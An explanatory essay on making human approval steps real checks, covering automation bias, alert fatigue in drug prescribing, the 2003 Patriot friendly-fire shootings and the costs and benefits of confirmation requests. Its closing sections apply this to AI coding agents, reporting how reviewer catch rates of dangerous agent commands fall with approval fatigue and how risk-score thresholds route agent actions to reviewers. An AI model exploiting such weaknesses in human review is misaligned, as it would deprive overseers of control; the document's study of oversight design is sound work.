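# Designing recommendations and confirmation requests that work as real checks

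## What a check is for and how it becomes a formality

Many automated systems need a person's approval before their output has any effect. For example, a doctor reviews a suggested diagnosis, or a bank employee releases a payment. Whether that person can catch a mistake depends a good deal on the design of the screen and of the job around it.

Suppose a clerk in a benefits office opens an application for housing support. The screen shows a risk score of 82, the line "Suggested decision: refuse" and a highlighted button marked "Confirm". A small link leads to the applicant's documents. She has sixty files to close before five o'clock. The suggested refusal is a *recommendation*, an automated output that proposes a judgement or action and leaves the decision to a person. The button is a *confirmation request*, a step at which the system asks a person to approve an action before going ahead.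 The clerk is the *reviewer*, the person who receives the recommendation or confirmation request. If she clicks "Confirm", the applicant gets a refusal letter with the clerk's name at the bottom. If she grants the support instead, she makes an *override*, an action that goes against the recommendation.

### Catching errors and having someone to answer for them

The clerk's click is supposed to stop wrong refusals and make somebody answerable for the refusals that go out. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list error correction and accountability as separate roles of the person in an automated process. Accountability, unlike error correction, needs only a name in a log, so the clerk provides it by clicking, whether or not she opened the documents.

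Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax office data and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, recounts in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that many employees passed the notices on without proper review, while working under targets that rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

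Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, thinks this kind of arrangement does harm beyond the errors it lets through. He compared 41 policy documents that call for a human role in government decisions with the research on how people use algorithmic advice. Most of that research suggests that people cannot provide the protection the policies rely on. The requirement then gives agencies a false sense of security about adopting a flawed system and takes pressure off the vendors and policymakers who chose it.

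People who must answer for a decision may look harder at it, so the two jobs could support each other. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes a flight simulation study in which participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors with an automated aid. But having to explain a decision is more demanding than having one's name attached to it. Cummings also argues that an interface can weaken the sense of responsibility by making users feel that the machine is in charge, and the clerk may well feel this way about the score when refusing an application.

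### Why reviewers stop looking

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output without looking for evidence against it, or despite such evidence. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an *error of commission*, the reviewer follows a wrong output, as when the clerk confirms a refusal although the payslips in the file show that the applicant qualifies. In an *error of omission*, the reviewer misses a problem because the automation did not point it out, as when the clerk accepts a forged payslip because the screen showed no warning.

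*Habituation* is a different process, in which people pay less attention to a signal because it comes often and rarely matters. The clerk's screen might also warn of an "address mismatch", when nearly every time the applicant has just written the flat number differently. Each of these is a *false alarm*, a warning or request about an item that was acceptable. After some weeks she closes the warnings without reading them, including the one about a real fraud. This can happen even if she doesn't trust the system and thinks, largely correctly, that the warnings are rubbish.

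Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) report the standard experiment on automation bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. Skitka's final report to NASA on the research programme, *Automation*, describes the design and results in detail. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while also pressing the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge went into its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials of a little more than eight minutes each.

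Half of the students had only the map and the gauges. The other half also had a monitoring aid, which announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events and give faulty directions, but that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid missed six events, and on six others it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, or 3%. Students with the aid missed 2.44, or 41%, although they had the same gauges and map. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

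Even so, the group with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. It gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, which outweighed its losses on the other twelve. So the experiment gives no reason to remove the aid, but it does cast doubt on the value of the person as a check on it. The aid alone was right on 88 of the 100 events, and adding a student with access to perfect instruments raised the total only to 88.67. The students corrected between five and six of the aid's twelve failures, but they got about five of the events wrong on which it had been correct.

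Accounts of these figures vary. Cummings writes that 39 out of 40 participants made errors of commission and "almost always" followed the wrong directives. The first claim is roughly right if it counts everyone who made at least one such error, but on average participants followed two in three of the wrong directives. Skitka's own report at one point puts the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but its averages give 59%. The trade magazine report *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) gives error rates of 65%, 41% and 3%, which agree with the averages.

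In at least one test, professional pilots did no better than the students, who were earning course credit and had little at stake. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available, yet nearly all of them shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

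The students made these errors even though they underrated the machine, putting its reliability at about 82% when it was 94%. The more a student agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task, the more errors of both kinds they made. People do less when they share a task with others, and Skitka suggests that they treat a computer as one of those others.

In a follow-up with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs, Skitka tested whether telling people to check would reduce errors. She told one group that they *must* verify every directive, and showed half of all participants the word "Verify" with each directive. Neither measure reduced errors by a statistically detectable amount, and nor did adding a second crew member. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance helped somewhat. Participants who got that explanation followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong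 directives, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Many screens still include an instruction to be careful, perhaps because it is easy to add.

### The better the machine, the worse prepared the person

All of this happened within an hour or two, but in *Ironies of Automation* the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote about what happens over years. Her examples were chemical plants and flight decks, where a control system runs the process and an operator watches it, ready to take over. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with the hard ones.

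Bainbridge describes what an operator needs in order to step in. Manual control is a physical skill that fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades without use, and it develops only through use and feedback on the results. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to act suddenly has no such time. And since the automation usually hands over when something has gone wrong, this operator needs more skill than average.

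Simply watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites laboratory vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Keeping a log does not solve this, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer decides faster than a person and uses more variables, even an attentive operator cannot follow its reasoning in real time. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, although the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job.

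A more reliable machine therefore makes its operator a less capable supervisor, because it fails less often and gives the operator less practice and less reason to watch. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, although buyers hope automation will reduce that investment.

Her paper is an argument that draws on other people's studies, and parts of it apply only to its setting, such as the need to stabilise a reactor. But the clerk could also once decide a housing application from the documents alone. After two years of confirming suggestions, she may have lost that skill, and a successor hired to confirm them will never have had it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Their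 users approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them ("approval fatigue").

### Four conditions for a meaningful check

A real check therefore requires more than a person's presence. The EDPS calls human oversight meaningful when it is active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than a procedural formality or a symbolic gesture. It offers this as a working definition, not an interpretation of the law, which has its own tests for human involvement. The definition is useful because it depends on oversight's effect on decisions, so an office cannot meet it just by showing that a confirmation button exists.

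For someone designing the step, the definition comes down to four conditions:

1. The reviewer can see the evidence, meaning the documents behind the score and not only the score.
2. The reviewer has time to look at it.
3. The reviewer can refuse. The software has to allow it, and so does the employer.
4. The reviewer refuses more often when the machine is wrong than when it is right.

A formal power to refuse can have little effect. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

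The other conditions describe the reviewer's situation, and meeting them does not guarantee the last, which describes a result. American judges see risk scores before deciding whether to release a defendant, and they are free to depart from those scores and regularly do. Green reports that they often override recommendations to release, which increases detention, and that they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. In the evidence he collects, the judges' overrides do not improve the decisions.

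How often reviewers agree with the machine is, by itself, weak evidence of how well they catch its errors. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Suppose ten out of 100 recommendations are wrong. One reviewer refuses five at random, which on average stops 0.5 wrong ones. Another refuses five, four of them wrong. Both agree with the machine 95% of the time, but their *catch rates*, the share of wrong recommendations that each reviewer stops, are 5% on average for the first and 40% for the second.

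Skitka's students weakly met the fourth condition. They resisted about 35% of the wrong directives and failed to respond correctly on only about 6% of the events where the aid was right, so they could tell right directives from wrong ones to some extent. Whether a catch rate of 35% is useful depends on how much harm the other 65% do, and a missed gauge in a simulator does far less harm than wrongly refusing a family housing support.

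Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, draw on philosophy, law and psychology to reach a similar list. They say an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes being able to keep paying attention) and fitting intentions, meaning that they want to prevent the harm. They argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible. If that is right, a reviewer who lacks the evidence or the power to refuse is not only a poor check but also hard to blame, so their signature does not properly assign responsibility either. Intentions are harder to build into a screen, and an employer can undermine them by setting a target, as Robodebt's managers did. They are still part of the fourth condition above, because staff who earn credit for the number of notices they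 send have little reason to stop the wrong ones.

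## Choosing who acts: advice, consent or veto

The housing office could have divided the work between the clerk and the software in other ways. The software could show her the documents and leave the rest to her. It could *advise*, by suggesting a refusal for her to write herself. At present it *acts by consent*, sending a letter only after she clicks "Confirm". It could instead *act unless vetoed*, sending every suggested refusal at five o'clock except the ones she has stopped. Or it could act alone and send the letters without asking anyone.

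This choice has to come before designing any screens, because it determines what happens when the clerk does nothing. If she is off sick, applicants wait under the consent arrangement but get refusals under the veto arrangement.

### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known ordering of these arrangements comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles remotely. The table paraphrases the condensed version of that scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) give in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

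| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Advice |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advice |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Consent |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts | Veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Acts alone |
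| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Acts alone |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Acts alone |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Acts alone |

The scale covers only who decides and who acts. A program that collects an applicant's records and puts the important ones on top has no clear place on it, even though it may greatly affect the outcome. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree.

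In the housing office, the software gathers the records and turns them into a score without human involvement, and the clerk takes part only in the final choice. If the score is wrong, her consent does not help unless she redoes part of the analysis.

Parasuraman and colleagues would judge a design first by its effects on the person's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and second by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. This order fits Bainbridge's argument that a more reliable machine can leave its operator less able to step in.

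### What speaks for each arrangement

Showing information suits work where the person has time and knows the subject. It is slow, but it keeps the person's skills in use. Advice suits work where the machine is right more often than the person and the person still has time to look at the evidence, but it brings the automation bias that Skitka measured.

Consent suits actions that are hard to undo and can wait. A bank cannot easily get money back from a fraudster, but most customers can tolerate a payment that arrives an hour late. Consent protects against a reviewer who is absent or hesitates, but not against one who approves by reflex. Suppose 100 wrong refusals reach the clerk, and she examines and stops 40. If she leaves the other 60 letters unopened, they stay unsent under consent but go out under a veto arrangement. If she clicks "Confirm" on all 60 to clear her queue, they go out under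 either arrangement.

A veto suits actions that are usually right, harmful to delay and easy to reverse. A warehouse program might reorder stock every night unless the manager cancels the order. If the manager misses a mistake, the warehouse can return the stock. The person with the veto needs enough time to notice the proposed action, understand it and stop it.

Letting a system act alone suits small, reversible actions, such as moving an email to a spam folder, and events that are too fast for people to respond to. A car's airbag has to inflate within a fraction of a second, so engineers have to design the sensors and test the system carefully beforehand.

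The hardest cases are both urgent and irreversible. Either waiting or acting may lead to deaths, and a person has perhaps a minute to work out which would.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects, and its computer classifies them and shows them to the crew as symbols. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

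Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army for more than 35 years. He writes that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. The Army at first told Patriot units not to use the automatic mode. Then they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and its apparent success led the Army to rely on it.

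Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's board of inquiry, the battery's crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules allowed.

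The crew's check added little to what the symbol had told them, although the missing reply looked like confirmation. The computer had already used the lack of a reply, along with flight profile and other features, to classify the object. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The Tornado's transponder, which answers queries, had a fault that its aircrew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of query, which all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The board thought a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

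Accounts differ on whether the crew agreed to this shot or failed to stop it. In the Ministry of Defence summary, the crew decide to engage and launch the missile. Hawley traces both 2003 shootings to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, calls the operating protocol "largely automatic".

The time available is also uncertain. Cummings writes that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, citing a 2003 Army report. Neither the RAF summary nor the Defense Science Board's contains that figure, and the one minute in the RAF summary is the time for deciding whether to fire at the Tornado. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a set of student slides by Bertuccelli (2004), gives 10 to 60 seconds for verifying and identifying a target, so ten seconds may be the bottom of a range. Cummings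 also dates the war to 2004 instead of 2003.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby. Nothing could then fire until someone made a launcher ready, so the veto became a makeshift form of consent.

On 2 April, near Karbala in central Iraq, two batteries and their command centre detected what they took for an Iraqi missile. The officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the battery was in automatic mode. In that mode his order amounted to consent to fire. The first available launcher fired and killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

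The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to US Central Command's summary of its own investigation, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But the news report *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's version. The sources also disagree about what the radar had detected. Central Command concluded that the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says that radar interference had created a track where there was no missile, and that the interceptor found the F/A-18 when it searched for its target.

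In either version, agreement between the batteries and the centre made everyone more confident, although they could all be wrong for the same reason. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation that relies on unnamed Army sources for the shooting, adds that the screen showed the missile's predicted impact point on the battery's own position. Pressing a tab would have shown the operators whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before they could check.

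Another battery, about 100 miles to the south, also saw the symbol for White's lead aircraft change to a missile, and it too had orders to launch. Riggs's sources say its officers had more time, waited to look at the flight data and held their fire. Both batteries belonged to the same battalion, so the extra time probably made the difference, though one pair of cases cannot prove it.

The official inquiries emphasised different causes. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder. The RAF board listed the transponder as one of several contributory factors, along with the broad classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the battery's isolation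 and training that taught crews to trust the system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes the Army's own board, which criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" at the expense of judgement.

After reviewing the whole campaign, the Defense Science Board judged that the largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war, in which Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

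US units made eleven engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Nearly one shot in five was therefore wrong, or about one wrong shot for every 20,000 sorties. The first rate matters to a person who has to consent or veto, because that person sees only the cases where the system proposes to fire. Eleven engagements are too few for a precise rate, but a lone missile symbol in a sky full of friendly aircraft still deserved much more suspicion than the same symbol during a mass attack.

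The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units' operations, went further after the second shooting and forbade them to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request approval, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. Requiring consent prevents action whenever getting it takes longer than the threat allows.

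Hawley also doubts that more control would be enough by itself. A general described the operators' job to him as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic, and Hawley thinks it unreasonable to expect reliable supervision under those conditions. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He accepts automatic mode when too many missiles attack at once for people to keep up.

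### What a pilot agrees to

The Patriot crews feared for their lives and had very little time, but an experiment with airline equipment suggests that consent also has a weakness that doesn't come from such pressure. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The automation proposed goals and actions, and the pilots could disallow them.

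Each scenario contained a different conflict. In some, the controller's instruction had incompatible goals, such as a height and a speed that the aircraft could not both reach by the same point. In others, the instruction was sound but the automated systems carried it out inappropriately.

With 30 pilots and eight scenarios, pilots had 240 occasions to notice a conflict. They often missed it, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the automation. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the instruction.

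A likely reason is that pilots can check an instruction against what they know about flying, but to check its execution they have to know what the computer will do after they agree. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready lacked this second kind of knowledge. A designer who relies on consent therefore has to make sure the reviewer understands what saying yes will trigger.

Pilots might do even worse on ordinary flights, because those rarely contain a conflict, while every scenario in the experiment did. But the results don't justify using a veto instead, because a veto requires the same understanding and usually leaves less time for it.

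### When the person makes the decision acceptable

Some organisations add a human step because people are more willing to use or tolerate a system if a person can intervene. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested this in an online experiment with 292 participants. For a prediction task, participants chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from another participant. Some had to delegate the prediction completely, while others could adjust the recommendation.

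Sele and Chugunova found that participants preferred an algorithm to an equally accurate human 66% of the time. Letting participants monitor and adjust the algorithm's recommendations raised this preference by seven percentage points but made the decisions less accurate. Participants had the power to refuse, one of the four conditions for a meaningful check, but they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate.

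Greater use could still be worth some lost accuracy. Suppose an algorithm is right 85% of the time and the staff are right 70% of the time. If staff may not adjust its output, they use it for 66 of 100 cases and decide the rest themselves, and the office gets 79.9 decisions right on average. If they may adjust it, they use it for 73 cases. The office then gets more decisions right only if those 73 are right more than about 83.6% of the time, so the adjustments can lower accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. In the experiment the algorithm was no more accurate than the human alternative, so greater use did not bring this benefit.

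Online participants in a prediction task differ greatly from trained professionals with a case file. Sele and Chugunova themselves expect the trade-off to depend on the system's reliability, the person's expertise and whether the person can see and understand the algorithm's inputs. Mosene, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) note that the human in the loop has already become a prominent regulatory tool, although little is known about the real conditions that affect such decisions.

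It also matters whose acceptance the organisation wants. The participants in the experiment could make adjustments themselves, so they at least knew how they were using that power, whereas the housing applicant knows only that a clerk signed the letter and may accept a refusal because of a review that hardly took place. If the clerk's main role is to make refusals acceptable, the office is asking applicants to trust it on false grounds. It would be better to tell them that software made the decision and to offer an appeal to someone who has time to read the file. The office should also not count on the clerk to catch errors when it estimates how many the system lets through.

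### A procedure for choosing

1. **Divide the task** into gathering, analysing, choosing and acting, and find out where the serious errors arise. If they arise in the analysis, the reviewer needs evidence that the analysis has not already used. The Patriot crew's query failed this test.

2. **Compare the time needed with the time available.** Measure how long ordinary staff take to notice a case, read the evidence and decide. A clerk with sixty files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If a proper reading takes twenty, she can check 24 files a day, and the other 36 get a signature.

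3. **Decide what silence should mean.** If a wrong action would do more harm than a delay, choose consent. If the delay would do more harm and people can undo the action, a veto is reasonable. If the action is both urgent and irreversible, neither default is safe, and the choice depends on how often the system is wrong in the cases where it proposes to act.

4. **Try the arrangement out** with some wrong outputs among the right ones. If reviewers do not refuse the wrong ones more often, the human step is not a check, however much people like having it.

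5. **Offer no human step if none could work.** This is the case if the reviewer cannot get independent evidence or cannot read it in time, and more staff, better training or a slower process would not help. The organisation can then let the system act alone within limits that people set in advance, or it can decide not to automate the action.

Setting limits in advance lets people decide when they have time to think. Commanders could reserve Patriot's automatic mode for mass missile attacks and keep it off when many friendly aircraft are flying. The housing office could let the software grant clear cases by itself, since the office may be able to recover money granted by mistake, and leave possible refusals to the clerk, with enough time to read them.

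## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

An organisation that wants a person's consent has to choose which actions need it. Asking about every action gives the person more chances to stop a mistake, but each request takes time, and people read requests less carefully when there are many.

### When a request is worth making

Suppose the housing office's software is about to change the bank account into which it pays an applicant's support, because someone has filled in a form on the website. The form may come from a fraudster. Without a check, the expected loss is the chance of fraud times the money that would be lost. Asking the clerk to confirm the change removes only part of this loss, because she catches only some frauds. A confirmation request is therefore worth making when

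*chance of harm × loss × catch rate > cost of asking*

Asking takes the clerk's time, delays honest applicants and causes trouble when she refuses a genuine change. If one change in 100 is fraudulent, a fraud costs €2,000 and she catches 20% of frauds, each request saves €4 on average. At €30 an hour, that pays for eight minutes of her time. If she catches only 5%, each request saves €1, which pays for two minutes.

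Her catch rate also depends on how many requests she gets, so adding one can lower it for the others. Suppose her other requests carry a total expected loss of €10,000, and one more request lowers her catch rate from 20% to 19.9%. She then misses another €10 of expected losses on those requests, which is more than the €4 that the new request saves.

Asking for approval less often can be safer. Suppose that two of 200 actions are harmful, and that a reviewer who has to approve all 200 catches 5% of the harmful ones on average. If a filter sends the reviewer only the 20 riskiest actions, the list might include 80% of the harmful ones, and the reviewer might catch 20% of those. The reviewer would then catch 16% of all the harmful actions on average, instead of 5%.

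| | Ask about all 200 | Ask about the 20 riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions the reviewer sees | 2 | 1.6 |
| Catch rate | 5% | 20% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Harmful actions that go ahead | 1.90 | 1.68 |

The filter stops three times as many harmful actions with a tenth of the requests. These numbers are assumed, but the catch rate could plausibly fall this much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that testers of a coding agent stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

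The filter breaks even if the shorter list contains only a quarter of the harmful actions, because the reviewer is four times as likely to catch each one. Twenty actions picked at random would contain a tenth of them, so the filter has to do two and a half times as well as chance. But if the longer list reduced the catch rate only from 20% to 18%, the filter would have to keep 90% of the harmful actions to break even. The case for asking less therefore depends on how much a longer list reduces the reviewer's attention.

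### Why doctors override drug alerts

Medicine has the longest record of confirmation requests. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software compares it with the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and warns of possible problems. The doctor can then change the prescription or override the alert.

Doctors override most alerts about drug interactions. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of these alerts and put the override rate at 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. A smaller review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put it at 90% across 16 studies.

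Many of these overrides are correct. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven gave a medical reason to act before the patient's next regular visit. For the other ten, the doctors were already dealing with the problem, or it did not matter for that patient. A doctor who always decided correctly would therefore override 91% of such alerts. But the doctors in this study had not acted on the one in eleven that mattered either, and these mistakes were hard to spot among a much larger number of sensible overrides.

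Doctors often have information that decision-support software lacks. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,243 alerts that advised treating high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode 59.6% of them, most often because they wanted to repeat the measurement, read the patient's records or talk to the patient first. Some wrote that the patient had once had a dangerous allergic reaction to the suggested drug, or did not have kidney disease.

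The same alert can also be more useful for some patients than for others. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning for patients whose genes make them break down certain painkillers slowly. In its data, doctors accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had a record of an earlier drug of this kind, and 96% (912 of 949) when there was no such record. If a patient has already taken a drug without trouble, the doctor has evidence against the warning.

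Some overrides are not justified. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which the share of overrides that expert judges rated appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Overrides of allergy alerts were usually rated appropriate, while the share for interaction alerts ranged from 0% to 95%. The reason doctors most often select is that they "will monitor" the patient, and O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from this whether they had read the alert.

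Alerts can still be useful when doctors override them often. In the trial behind Samal's figures, doctors who saw the alerts took the recommended action for 49.9% of patients, against 34.6% for doctors who did not see them. Some overrode the alert but prescribed the drug later. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) found better prescribing in 58 of 69 studies of alerts. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because most of the studies were of poor quality and only eight of the 13 randomised trials found a benefit.

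### What makes people stop responding

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue. Clinicians may be overloaded, with more uninformative alerts than they have time to sort through. Or they may become desensitised, so that any alert loses its effect after they have seen it for some months.

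The researchers used records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York, from 2010 to mid-2013. The records included about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference to acceptance.

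The 30% figure implies that, past some point, adding reminders reduces the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician accepts 40% of reminders when there is one per visit, and each further reminder lowers the acceptance rate for all of them by 30%. One reminder then leads to 0.40 acceptances per visit, two to 0.56, three to 0.59 and four to 0.55. This is only an illustration, since Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and did not change the number of reminders. They adjusted for how ill the patients were, but clinicians with many reminders may have differed in other ways.

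Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. Of six newly introduced reminders, only the one for flu vaccination was accepted less often after an early peak, probably because patients who came late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to settle the question, and the researchers cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

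After clinicians had overridden a drug alert once, they overrode it again for the same patient 99.9% of the time, and almost a third of the drug alerts were repeats. The catch rate of a repeat alert is therefore close to zero, and under the expected-cost rule it is hardly ever worth showing unless something about the patient has changed. Likewise, the housing clerk's "address mismatch" warning could appear once for each applicant, and again only if the address changes.

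### Ranking the requests or removing some

A hospital can keep its alerts but make the serious ones look different. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two American teaching hospitals. Both hospitals used the same service to detect interactions, but only one displayed the alerts differently by severity.

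Doctors at the hospital with ranked alerts complied with 29% of them, against 10% at the other hospital. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the 100% reflects hard stops, which doctors could not click past. Moderately severe alerts make a fairer comparison, and compliance with those was also 29% against 10%. Other differences between the two hospitals may explain part of the gap. Doctors can also comply with pointless alerts, so compliance doesn't measure whether their decisions were correct.

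Removing some alerts has had less effect on how often people accept the rest. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore that stopped showing interaction alerts below the "severe" level. The share of drug orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and doctors and other staff accepted the alerts on 7.4% of these orders, up from 5.3%.

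Even that small rise may not mean that people paid more attention. Severe alerts may always have been accepted more often, and the hospital's data did not separate them before the change. Among orders with a single alert, acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. The number of accepted interaction alerts also fell, from 398 to 175 over five months. Whether the hospital gained depends on how much harm those 223 additional acceptances would have prevented, and the study did not measure harm to patients.

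That loss can be small if most of the benefit comes from a few alerts. Weingart, Simchowitz and Padolsky (2009) studied 279,476 prescriptions with alerts in Massachusetts and asked an expert panel to estimate the injuries prevented. The panel's estimates imply one prevented injury for every 331 alerts, and 10% of the alerts accounted for 60% of the prevented injuries. A system that showed only those 10% would prevent more injuries than before if doctors became at least 1.7 times as likely to respond to each useful alert. The Baltimore results suggest that showing fewer alerts doesn't automatically make doctors more likely to respond.

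A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units had better results. The researchers limited drug interaction alerts to combinations that are dangerous in intensive care, where staff already watch patients closely. Patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations. However, four of the units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so the reduction reflects both introducing alerts and filtering them.

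### A model in which more checking becomes less safe

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the same trade-off for AI agents that write and run code. Turan collected 125 possible actions, such as installing a software package or deleting files, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules or a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions whose scores reached a chosen threshold went to a reviewer, and the rest went ahead.

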